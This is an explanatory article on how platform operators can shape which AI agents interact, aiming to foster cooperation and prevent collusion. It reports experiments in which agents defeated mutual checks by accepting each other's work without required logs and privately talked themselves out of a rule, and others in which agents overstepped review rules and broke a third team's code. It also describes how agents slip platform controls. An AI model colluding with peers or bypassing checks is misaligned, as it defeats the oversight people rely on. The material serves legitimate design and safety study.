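# Choosing Who Interacts with Whom Among AI Agents: Network Design for Cooperation and Against Collusion

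## Background: networks, cooperation and collusion among agents

Network design for AI agents means deciding which agents on a shared system can meet, message, hire, copy or compete with which others. An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions over time to pursue a goal, usually for a person or company. Anyone who runs a platform of agents makes these decisions, either deliberately or by leaving the default settings alone. These choices affect whether agents help one another and whether agents that should be rivals collude against their customers.

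OKX AI is a current example. The crypto exchange OKX opened it in beta on 30 June 2026 as a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). A company representative called it "Upwork for Agents", after the freelancing site, in The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Builders list their agents' services and prices, and agents that need work done post jobs and pay when the work arrives. Other agents compete for those jobs by bidding, according to Sandmark's *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*.

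OKX's rules for agent jobs in effect define a network of who interacts with whom. The documentation (OKX, 2026) describes three roles. A User Agent publishes tasks and reviews the results, an Agent Service Provider does the work, and an Evaluator Agent votes on disputes between them. Agents in these roles message one another directly over encrypted channels, without a person approving each step. Each agent also has one persistent identity, which collects a reputation across all its jobs. OKX could have chosen differently, for example by assigning providers to User Agents at random or giving every agent a new name for each job, and the agents would then have faced quite different incentives.

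Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) argue in *Diagon* that market rules for agents become hard to change once they are embedded in infrastructure and transaction histories. They therefore built Diagon, an experimental market in which researchers can vary the rules before anyone deploys them.

### Links, degree and six network forms

An interaction network, or topology, is the pattern of who can interact with whom. Each agent is a node, and a link between two nodes means that those agents can interact. Linked agents are called neighbours, and an agent's degree is its number of neighbours.

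A population of agents usually has several networks at once, and a link stands for a different kind of interaction in each. If two providers on OKX AI never hire each other but bid for the same jobs every day, they have no link in the hiring network but a strong one in the network of rivals.

Agents may also use only some of the links they are allowed. Liu and colleagues put 25 language-model agents into a market where each could post jobs and bid on the others' jobs, so almost any agent could trade with any other. The agents concentrated their trade in a narrower network. Some came to act mainly as clients and others mainly as contractors, and pairs formed reciprocal trading relationships.

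Six forms come up again and again. The table shows each of them with six agents.

| Form | Layout with six agents | Links | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | One hub has a link to each of the other five, who have no links among themselves | 5 | 5 for the hub, 1 for the rest |
| Chain | The agents stand in a line, each with a link to the next | 5 | 1 at the ends, 2 in between |
| Ring | A chain whose two ends also share a link | 6 | 2 |
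| Complete network | Every agent has a link to every other | 15 | 5 |
| Separate clusters | Two groups of three, with every possible link inside a group and none between groups | 6 | 2 |
| Two-sided market | Three buyers and three sellers, with a link from each buyer to each seller and none within a side | 9 | 3 |

A team of agents usually forms a star when one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. A pipeline, in which each agent passes its output to the next, is a chain. A shared channel where every agent reads every other agent's messages is a complete network. Rings are rarer in practice, but theorists like them because they are simple enough to analyze by hand. Hiring on OKX AI is close to a two-sided market, but the same agent can be both a seller and a buyer.

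Two networks can have different structures even when every agent has the same degree. In both the ring and the separate clusters, every agent has two neighbours and there are six links in total. But a rumour, an error or a malicious instruction can spread to every agent in the ring, while in the clusters it stays within one group of three.

### The donation game

Most of the theory of cooperation on networks uses a simple model called the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players does best by defecting. A cooperator gives up an amount c, called the cost, so that its partner receives a larger benefit, b. A defector gives up nothing, so its partner receives nothing from it.

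Suppose two agents can each check the other's work before it goes to a client. A check uses 1 unit of the checker's computing and saves the other agent 3 units of rework, so b = 3 and c = 1. Both agents decide at the same time. The table gives the payoff to the agent choosing the row, in the layout that *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) treats as standard.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
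|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Agent defects** | b = 3 | 0 |

Each column shows the agent's payoffs for one choice by its partner. If the partner checks, the agent gets 3 by skipping its own check and 2 by doing it. If the partner skips, the agent gets 0 by skipping and −1 by checking. The agent gets 1 unit more by skipping whatever the partner does, so in a single meeting it does better by defecting. Both agents can work this out, so they end up with 0 each when they could have had 2 each. Neither can fix this alone, because an agent that starts checking while its partner does not moves from 0 to −1.

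The ratio b/c, here 3, measures how much good a unit of sacrifice does. A network that can favour cooperation does so when b/c is above a threshold, which differs from network to network. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) gave a general method for calculating this threshold.

Real exchanges between agents are more complicated than the donation game. In Diagon's market, the contractor is guaranteed only half its winning bid, and the client decides whether to pay the rest after seeing the work. The contractor can therefore skimp on the work, and the client can then underpay. Liu and colleagues found that trade in this market produced real gains, but that payment problems persisted. The donation game reduces the exchange to a single decision, which makes it possible to see the effect of the network itself.

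### Why local interaction can protect cooperators

A complete network, in which every agent interacts with every other, gives cooperators no protection. For example, suppose three cooperators and three defectors all play the donation game with one another. Each cooperator receives 3 from each of the two other cooperators and gives up 1 for each of its five neighbours, for a net payoff of 1. Each defector receives 3 from each of the three cooperators and gives up nothing, for a payoff of 9. If agents copy whoever is doing well, they copy defectors. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection always works against cooperators on a complete network.

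Suppose three cooperators sit side by side on a long ring and everyone else defects. The middle cooperator receives 6 from its two cooperating neighbours and gives up 2, which leaves it with 4. The cooperators at the two ends of the block are left with 1 each. Each defector next to the block gets 3 from its cooperating neighbour, and the defectors further out get 0 because all their neighbours defect.

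Whether the block grows depends on how strategies spread. Suppose that at each step one randomly chosen agent copies a neighbour's strategy, and is more likely to copy the neighbour that earns more. The defector just outside the block is between a cooperator earning 1 and a defector earning 0, so if chosen, it is more likely to become a cooperator. A cooperator at the edge of the block is between the middle cooperator, which earns 4, and the outside defector, which earns 3, so if chosen, it is more likely to remain a cooperator. The block can shrink on any given step, but it tends to grow.

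This is called network reciprocity. Cooperation survives because cooperators mostly meet other cooperators near them in the network. Even simple agents can sustain it. The cooperators in the example remember nothing and help every neighbour, including the defector that exploits them. They do well as a group because they mostly help one another, while a defector that turns its neighbours into defectors soon has nobody left to exploit. The idea goes back to computer simulations that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews the mathematical theory developed around it over the past two decades.

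Whether cooperators spread also depends on the update rule, which is the assumption about how agents change strategy. At the border of the block, a cooperator with 1 sits beside a defector with 3. If successful agents spread by replacing a random neighbour's strategy with a copy of their own, the defector reproduces more often and the border moves in its favour. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that under this rule selection never favours cooperators, however few neighbours each agent has. The accuracy of any prediction about a network therefore depends on how well the update rule describes the way its agents change strategy.

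The exact results also mostly assume weak selection, meaning that success in the game only slightly affects who gets copied. It is an open question how well this theory describes a given set of AI agents, which may not copy their neighbours at all. In Diagon, the platform does the copying. Every six rounds, it removes the poorest agent in the market and duplicates the richest, wherever they trade. The argument about the ring does not directly apply there, since the new strategy need not come from a neighbour.

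### Direct reciprocity between two agents

Cooperation can also survive between two agents with no wider network if they meet repeatedly and remember each other, which is called direct reciprocity. Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the partner's previous move. A harsher strategy, Grim, cooperates until the partner defects once and then never cooperates again.

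If the two checking agents meet five times on average and both play tit-for-tat, each earns 2 per meeting, or about 10 in all. An agent that always defects against a tit-for-tat partner earns 3 at the first meeting and nothing after that, so it does worse than if it had cooperated. *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) uses a model in which reciprocators hold out against defectors when the chance of another meeting exceeds the cost c divided by the benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, that chance must be greater than one in three.

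Cooperation is harder to start. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses 1 at its first meeting with each of them and never recovers it, so a population in which everyone defects can stay that way. When all agents mix freely, direct reciprocity never gives cooperators an advantage at every possible mix of strategies. Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that on a network it can. Where neighbours compete to be copied, as in the example of the block on the ring, every condition they examined for reciprocators to succeed was easier to meet on a network than in a freely mixing population. How much the network adds depends on how long partnerships last. If agents change strategy after a few meetings, cooperation has to rely on network reciprocity, but if the same partners meet almost without end, it depends almost entirely on memory and the shape of the network matters little.

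A platform operator has to provide different conditions for the two mechanisms. Network reciprocity requires agents to have few neighbours and pick up strategies from them. Direct reciprocity requires that the same two agents are likely to meet again, and that each can recognise the other and see what it did last time. A persistent identity like the one on OKX AI helps with direct reciprocity. It also lets agents judge strangers by their record with others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity.

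### Tacit collusion

In this field, cooperation means only that one agent gives something up to benefit another, and it may leave people outside the pair worse off.

Suppose two agents sell the same translation service to eight buyers. Each job costs the seller 1 unit of computing, and each seller lists a price of either 2 or 4. All eight buyers will pay 2, but only four of them will pay 4. If both sellers charge 2, each gets four jobs and a profit of 4. If both charge 4, half the buyers leave, and each seller does two jobs at a profit of 3 per job, for a total of 6. If one charges 2 and the other charges 4, seven buyers go to the cheaper seller, which earns a profit of 7. The eighth buyer stays with the expensive seller out of habit, and that seller earns 3.

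| | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 4** | 6 | 3 |
| **Seller charges 2** | 7 | 4 |

Subtracting 4 from every profit, so that profits are measured relative to what the sellers earn when both charge 2, gives 2, −1, 3 and 0. These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where charging 4 is cooperation and undercutting is defection. If the sellers meet only once, each earns more by undercutting, so both charge 2, which benefits the buyers. Economists call 2 the competitive price because no seller gains from a one-off change in price, given the others' prices.

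Now suppose the sellers list new prices every day, and each can see what the other charged the day before. Each follows tit-for-tat, charging 4 if its rival charged 4 yesterday and 2 otherwise. A seller that undercuts makes 7 instead of 6 today. From tomorrow its rival charges 2, and the seller makes 4 a day for as long as the price war lasts. It gains 1 once and loses 2 a day afterwards, so it keeps its price at 4 unless it expects the market to close very soon.

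Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group or defeats a rule meant to protect them. It is tacit when the agents' reactions to one another sustain it without any agreement. The two sellers have made no deal and sent no messages, so a platform that blocked messages between them would change nothing. Four buyers go without a translation and the other four pay double, but the payoff table includes none of them.

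For sellers, then, holding a price is the same game as checking a partner's work. Both are easier when the agents are few, meet often, recognise each other and can see what the other did last time. A persistent identity lets a marketplace client return to the provider that did careful work. It can also let two providers that often compete for the same jobs learn that neither gains by cutting its price.

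## Finding out which links the platform controls

Before an operator can encourage careful checking or discourage price-fixing, it has to know which links it can change. It can find out by listing, for each pair of agents, who can create the link, who can cut it, and what passes along it, such as messages, money, work or price data. It also records who owns each agent and whether the two can interact outside the platform. A system with 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, so in practice the operator groups agents by role and makes one entry for each pair of roles.

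Price data is the easiest item to miss, because sellers can see each other's prices without exchanging messages, and an inventory that listed only messages would show no link between them. The two translation sellers in the earlier example kept their prices up this way. Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites research which found that margins rose 28% in local markets with two competing firms once both adopted pricing software. Prices did not change where a station had no local competitor.

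### Hard and soft controls

A hard control, such as permissions, message routing or matching, determines whether two agents can interact at all. For example, if the platform assigns each job to one provider, no other provider can take it. A soft control, such as search rankings, recommendations, defaults or fees, only makes an interaction more or less likely. If an agent can use some effort or money to get a link that the operator would rather it didn't have, the control is soft.

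The same feature can be hard on one platform and soft on another. If search is the only way to learn a provider's address, leaving a provider out of the results cuts it off from every client. If clients keep the addresses of providers they have already used, it loses only new clients.

### Workers under one owner

An operator has the most control when it owns every agent, as Anthropic does in its research system. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent works out a strategy for the user's question and launches several subagents to search in parallel. Each subagent explores a different aspect of the question and condenses its findings for the lead, according to Anthropic's account as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. The lead creates the links and receives all the results, so the network is a star.

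Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets the owner choose between a star network and a denser one. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a subagent returns its result to the agent that started it, although named subagents can also message each other. In an "agent team", an experimental feature that is off by default, any member can message any other. The team is therefore a complete network, which affects how errors spread and which agents catch them.

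An owner who has enabled agent teams can end up with the denser network without anyone asking for a team. Claude sometimes names its subagents so that it can message them later, and any subagent it names in the lead's session then starts as a full team member.

Claude Code also has several hard controls. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that the owner can list the types of subagent that a coordinating agent may start, and a request for any other type fails. Team members cannot recruit members of their own, and the lead cannot transfer its role. In one mode, a classifier reviews each message between agents and can block it before delivery. If the system denies a team member permission for an action, the member cannot get around the denial by passing the action to another member.

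OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, lets subagents start subagents of their own. By default, the chain can go five levels deep, with up to five active subagents under each agent, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Five full levels would contain 3,905 subagents, but a separate cap limits how many run at once. An operator can lower the depth to one. Another rule removes every subagent's tools for listing other agents and messaging other sessions. This is a strict control because, according to OpenClaw, ordinary permission settings cannot restore those tools.

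Even here, an owner can overlook the link that a shared file creates. Two workers that can edit the same file can pass information through it, whatever the messaging rules are. Anthropic recommends giving each team member its own set of files so that members don't overwrite each other's work. For subagents, the owner can go further and give each one a separate copy of the project.

### Markets where agents have different owners

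A market's operator controls where agents meet but not the agents themselves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Everything goes through a central server, which offers five actions: searching, sending a text, proposing an order, paying and collecting new messages.

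Only the customers' agents can search, so a restaurant's agent cannot look for customers or other restaurants and has to wait until someone writes to it. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which makes 30,000 possible links between a customer and a business. There are also 44,850 pairs of businesses, and the search tool doesn't link any of them.

The researchers then varied how many businesses each search returned. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, total consumer welfare (the value of the orders that met customers' needs, minus everything customers paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a few businesses however many they saw, so the agents did not use most of the links the operator allowed.

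Search ranking affected the agents' choices far less than the order in which proposals arrived. With three identical businesses in the results, the stronger models chose each about equally often, although one small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time. Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, though in the mildest case it was 4.5 times. With these agents, reordering the search results would have changed little, but an operator might have changed a lot by collecting the proposals and delivering them in random order. The models date from 2025 or earlier and did not learn from one deal to the next, so an operator today would need to repeat the test on the agents using its platform.

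In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025, with a budget of $100 each. The agents traded in Slack, the office messaging system, without going back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

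Any agent could make an offer to any other, so the permitted network was complete. The operator controlled timing by having a program pick the next agent at random, so no agent could win a sale just by replying faster. Agents had to trade in the channel, but their owners worked in the same office and could have talked to one another.

Anthropic also decided which model represented each person. It ran four copies of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but participants rated both models' deals as equally fair. A matching rule that often pairs strong agents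 with weak ones could therefore move money from some owners to others with few complaints to alert the operator.

### Networks where agents find each other

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht began work on it in January 2026 and set up his own OpenClaw agent, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. By 2 February, Moltbook was reporting more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Agents post, comment and vote, and they choose whom to answer.

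*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that most contact in the network went in one direction only and that a small number of agents received most of the attention. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) tested the effect of removing agents. Removing them at random left most of the network connected, but removing the ones with the most links quickly broke it apart. Agents that wrote to many others were especially important for keeping it connected. An operator that can suspend accounts could therefore reshape the whole network by suspending a few highly connected agents, as long as their owners can't come back under new names.

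Moltbook had trouble telling who its users were. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, an unsecured database let people pose as agents, and people had staged some of the most famous posts. On 10 March 2026, Meta agreed to buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Agent identity was a large part of the site's appeal to Meta. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes Meta vice president Vishal Shah describing a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

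Agents can also interact without a shared site. In April 2025, Google published the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, as a common language for agents from different makers. More than 150 organisations now support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent publishes a "card", a small file describing itself, at a standard web address. Other agents can fetch the card there or look it up in a registry. An owner can also build those details into an agent in advance, which A2A Project's *Agent discovery* calls direct configuration.

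No single operator controls such a network, but whoever runs a registry controls part of it. Google's registry checks that an agent's card follows the A2A specification before listing it, according to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*. Refusing to list an agent doesn't fully block contact, since anyone who has its address can still reach it. So far this matters more inside companies than between them. In July 2026 the software firm Lumar described A2A as standard on enterprise agent platforms but still rare on the open web.

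### How agents get round the controls

Free choice of partners weakens soft controls first. A client that has found a good provider can return to it without searching, and the search ranking then has no effect on that pair. In the Diagon market, agents that could trade with almost anyone settled into a much narrower set of partners. Hard controls also weaken once two agents can exchange outside addresses, because a pair the platform blocks can continue over A2A or email, where the operator can't see what they do.

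Letting owners easily register new identities does more damage. If an operator bans an agent, the owner can register another. If it limits each provider to five clients, an owner with ten accounts can serve fifty. Reputation also becomes less effective, because a provider with a bad record can start again with a clean one. In Magentic Marketplace, registering takes only a name and a description, which is reasonable in a simulation but would be risky with real money. Accounts can also far outnumber active agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) studied about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, a small fraction of the platform's 1.5 million sign-ups, though the two counts may not cover the same dates.

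Suppose a provider can gain 20 by taking payment for a job and delivering nothing. If new accounts are free, it can do this repeatedly under different names. If each new account requires a deposit of 25, which the platform keeps when a provider cheats, the provider loses 5 each time. But the deposit also keeps out honest newcomers who can't afford it. Tying accounts to verified owners avoids that problem and lets a ban apply to everything the owner runs.

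Neither measure affects agents that meet elsewhere. In August 2026 the writer Howard Rheingold posted the welcome text of 1F916, a forum for agents. According to that text, the forum has no login or accounts, and a key is the only identity an agent needs (Rheingold, 2026). Two sellers banned from messaging each other on a marketplace could talk there under names that nobody can connect to them.

### An inventory for 100 agents

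A hypothetical translation market has 60 buyers, 30 sellers and 10 checkers. Each buyer works for a different firm. One company owns seven of the sellers, and 23 other companies own one each. The platform owns the checkers, which review every translation before delivery and have no internet access. Buyers find sellers through a search that shows ten results with their prices. Anyone with an email address can open an account.

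| Pair | Number of pairs | What passes | Who creates the link | Who can cut it | Owners | Contact outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | 1,800 | Messages, work, money | The buyer, after a search | Either agent, or the platform | Different | Likely after a first job |
| Two sellers | 435 | Prices | The platform, by showing prices | The platform, in part | Same for 21 pairs | Possible |
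| Two buyers | 1,770 | Reviews of sellers | A buyer that posts a review | The platform | Different | Possible |
| Seller and checker | 300 | Drafts, corrections | The platform, at random | The platform | Different | None |
| Buyer and checker | 600 | Quality scores | The platform | The platform | Different | None |
| Two checkers | 45 | Notes in a shared file | The platform | The platform | Same | None |

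The platform has firm control over the 945 pairs that include a checker, about 19% of the total. It can assign checkers at random, rotate them or stop them sharing notes, and no outside owner can undo these changes. With buyers and sellers, it mainly controls the first meeting. After that, the two can swap addresses and leave, though they may stay if the platform offers something they would miss, such as the checking.

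As the ownership column shows, seven of the ten sellers on a page of search results could belong to the same company, so a buyer that seems to be comparing ten competitors may be comparing only four. The platform could show only one seller per owner, but it would first have to verify who owns each seller.

The sellers cannot message one another on the platform, but each can see all the others' prices. Hiding prices from seller accounts would not help much, because a seller could open a buyer account with a new email address and run a search. To cut that link, the platform would have to verify its buyers as well.

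## Deciding which cooperation to encourage

Once an operator knows which links it can change, and before it chooses a network, it has to decide which pairs of agents it wants to cooperate. The benefit-to-cost ratio b/c leaves out harm to anyone outside the pair, so a network that favours cooperation does so even when the cooperation harms outsiders.

### Counting the harm to outsiders

Suppose an act lowers the acting agent's payoff by 1, raises its partner's by 3 and lowers the combined payoff of people outside the pair by h. Its total value is 2 − h. The table compares two such acts.

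| Act | Cost to actor (c) | Benefit to partner (b) | Cost to outsiders (h) | b/c | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a fault report | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Supporting a rival's high price | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | −3 |

A network with a threshold ratio of 2 favours both fault reporting and price-fixing. If the operator rearranges the links so that the threshold rises to 4, it discourages the price-fixing but loses the fault reports too. To keep the fault reports without the price-fixing, the operator has to treat the two kinds of interaction differently.

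The figure of 5 matches the example of the two translation sellers in the background section. At the high price, four buyers pay 2 more each, or 8 in total. If each of the four who no longer buy would have gained 0.5 from a translation at the old price, the buyers lose 10 in total, or 5 per seller, while the two sellers together gain only 4.

Most of that harm occurs only when both sellers take part. If just one raises its price, only the buyer that stays with it loses, paying 2 more. The sellers' combined profit rises by the same amount, so an operator that looked at one seller at a time would find no net loss. The operator therefore has to count the harm from the whole arrangement.

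It also has to decide whose losses count. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) leaves that judgement to the platform operator, since it is hard to say whether an AI agent is better or worse off. This is practical, but operators have their own interests. In the translation example, sales total 16 whether buyers purchase eight jobs at 2 or four at 4. A platform that takes a 10% commission earns 1.6 either way, so its operator could not tell from those earnings that the buyers had lost 10.

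Harm can also come from agents that are only trying to help. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave pairs of agents separate programming tasks in a shared codebase, with no shared reward. One agent needed a change to a file that the other owned. The researchers told the agents to send such requests to a reviewer, then made the reviewer unavailable. In 58.8% of runs, the owner made at least one such change anyway, as a favour.

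A third team, which took no part in the favours, also depended on some of these files. To see whether a favour had harmed that team, the researchers ran the team's tests, undid the favour and checked whether the failures went away. On tasks where the obvious change would break the third team's software, 43.7% of completed favours did break it, although a safe alternative always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost no harm, while the other three models caused harm in 25% to 75% of these favours, depending on the model and the warm-up tasks.

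Much of this harm seems to have occurred because the agents didn't know they were causing it. When GPT-6-Luna agents were told exactly which of their changes had broken something, the harmful share fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, and the agents did more favours than before. So if a useful relation has a harmful side effect, an operator can try to reduce h before cutting the link. This won't work for price-fixing, because buyers necessarily pay more when two sellers hold a price above the competitive level.

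### Sorting relations into three groups

For each pair of roles in its inventory, the operator can ask who else would lose if the two agents helped each other as much as they could.

If nobody would, the operator should encourage the relationship. This applies to most agents that produce something together, such as a client and its contractor or two workers on the same project. They benefit from repeated contact, shared records and long memories.

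If customers benefit from the two agents competing, as with rival sellers or bidders, the operator can let them trade with each other but should give them few private channels and little reason to expect that favours will be returned.

If people rely on one agent's judgement of another, the operator should keep the two agents independent. A checker must not gain from approving a worker's output, either directly or through a returned favour. The checker still needs to see the work, so the operator cannot remove the link between them entirely.

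*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists several kinds of cooperation that productive human societies already forbid. Firms that coordinate their prices are not dealing with each other at arm's length. Students who share exam answers and journal reviewers who ask authors for payment undermine independent judgement.

Here is one way to sort the 4,950 pairs in the hypothetical translation market.

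| Pair | Number | Treatment | Who could lose if they colluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | 1,800 | Foster | Usually nobody |
| Two sellers with different owners | 414 | Arm's length | Buyers |
| Two sellers with the same owner | 21 | Foster, but show buyers a single competitor | Buyers who take them for rivals |
| Two buyers | 1,770 | Foster | Sellers, if the buyers post false reviews |
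| Seller and checker | 300 | Independent | Buyers |
| Buyer and checker | 600 | Independent | Sellers, if a low score brings the buyer a refund |
| Two checkers | 45 | Depends on the job | Buyers |

Two checkers can usefully share notes on common mistakes. But if the second checker's job is to catch what the first one missed, the platform should hide the first one's verdict until the second has decided.

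Firms that are both suppliers and rivals are harder to classify. Suppose two sellers compete for the same jobs, and one also hires the other for German legal texts. The operator can classify their dealings instead of the firms. The two firms need to exchange drafts, deadlines and payments for the subcontract, but neither needs to know what the other is bidding elsewhere. The platform could give the subcontract its own channel and require each firm to use separate agents, with separate memories, for subcontracting and pricing.

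That separation may fail, because a payment for German legal work can hide a reward for staying out of an auction, and a supplier can punish a rival's price cut by delivering late. If the operator can't prevent this, it has to weigh the link's value against the added risk of collusion. Suppose the subcontract creates 20 units of value a month and price-fixing between the two firms would destroy 60. The link is then worth keeping only if it raises the chance of price-fixing by less than about 33 percentage points. Choosing a supplier that doesn't compete with the buyer would avoid the problem.

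The operator's rules should cover both the agents that ask for help and the agents that give it. When Choudhury and colleagues told GPT-6-Luna agents to send requests only to the reviewer, owners still did favours on 61% of tasks, down from 86%, because they could read the requests in a shared channel. The harmful share hardly changed. Telling agents to edit only the files their own task required stopped the favours completely. But when the reviewer was away, the agents that needed help finished none of their tasks, so a rule this strict needs an available reviewer.

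### When two agents check each other's work

Independence is hardest to keep when two agents check each other. *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied this arrangement, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reused the set-up and describes it in detail. The two agents go through ten episodes together and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing a piece of code, and the system logs what the agent's tools did. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete log.

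No agent can satisfy this rule, because the logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters and an agent can send only about 1,000 per episode, in messages of up to 200. The only permitted verdict is therefore to reject. Yet the reward depends on whether the work was correct. Both agents see a joint score, with 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth, and then write private notes for later episodes.

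In Luo and colleagues' runs, the partner's work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting it without checking earned an average of 8.7 points, while rejecting it without checking earned 1.3. Accepting earns more points than rejecting whenever the partner is right more than half the time, so the incentive to accept work without checking it grows as agents become more competent.

Shi and colleagues tested ten models. In 93.6% of runs, both agents accepted without the logs in at least one episode. The table shows how often this happened on ten of the fifty task sequences, as Luo and colleagues calculated from the published records.

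| Model | Episodes in which both agents broke the rule | Tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86% |

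Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but still broke the rule in most episodes, so choosing a more capable model would not have fixed the problem.

The agents generally followed the rule at first, then convinced themselves to stop. Of 100 agents running Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a private note loosening the rule before they first accepted without a log. Other pairs openly agreed to loosen it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) quotes a Gemini agent proposing to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Cahyono also ran 15 pairs of each of three models without any reward, and none of those pairs broke the rule together.

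This counts as collusion in the sense used here, because it defeats a check that other people might rely on. In Luo and colleagues' runs with the untrained Qwen3.6-27B, 10.5% of verdicts approved work that was wrong. But Cahyono considers the first breach a reasonable response to a rule that nobody could follow, which seems fair. The experiment is better evidence about badly designed checking than about a general tendency of agents to conspire. Accepting was also rewarded regardless of what the other agent did, so giving each worker a different checker would not have removed the incentive to accept.

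Removing the message limit so that agents could share evidence worked much better. Cahyono did this with pairs that were already colluding, then planted faulty work. The agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Replacing one of the two agents was less effective because the remaining agent kept accepting unverified work.

An operator could instead fine agents for approving bad work, but the fine would have to be large. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. By Luo and colleagues' formula, the extra fine for approving faulty work must exceed about 11 when partners are right 87% of the time, and 36 when they are right 95% of the time.

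Luo and colleagues avoided this by training Qwen3.6-27B with a reward based on evidence. A right verdict with the full log scored 1, rejecting without the log scored 0, and accepting without it scored -1, even if the work was good. After training, the share of episodes in which both agents broke the rule fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how many tasks they solved. An operator could reward its checkers on the same basis, although the experiment doesn't show how agents without the training would respond.

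### Whether better cooperators are safer

Researchers disagree about how far to improve agents' general ability to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues argue that agents should get better at understanding others, communicating, making believable commitments and building institutions. For example, a self-driving car that needs to cross a busy lane has to convince the car behind that it will move on and not block the way.

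Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that such abilities are necessary wherever many AI systems and people interact. They imagine rival reservation agents that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants even though each agent does its own job well. Hammond and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can cause disasters together even if each one faithfully serves its own user.

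Two sellers could use the same abilities to keep prices high. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) points out that communication and coordination help agents solve shared tasks but also give them opportunities to collude when they compete. Even *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways to sustain cooperation, recommends caution for this reason. Hammond and colleagues add that many AI safety methods have one system oversee or challenge another. Those methods fail if the two systems work together.

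Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge the danger, but suggest that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability will usually do more good than harm. They give three reasons:

- Cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller.
- Better cooperators may also get better at threats and deception, but gains in those skills tend to cancel out when everyone has them, while gains in cooperation add up.
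- In both evolution and human history, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones.

The price-fixing example shows the limit of the first argument, since the buyers lost more than the sellers gained. The second argument depends on the gains being shared. If sellers use capable agents and buyers shop for themselves, the two sides' gains won't cancel out. The historical argument offers some support, but a group can also grow large by taking from its neighbours. Dafoe and colleagues themselves treat the question as open.

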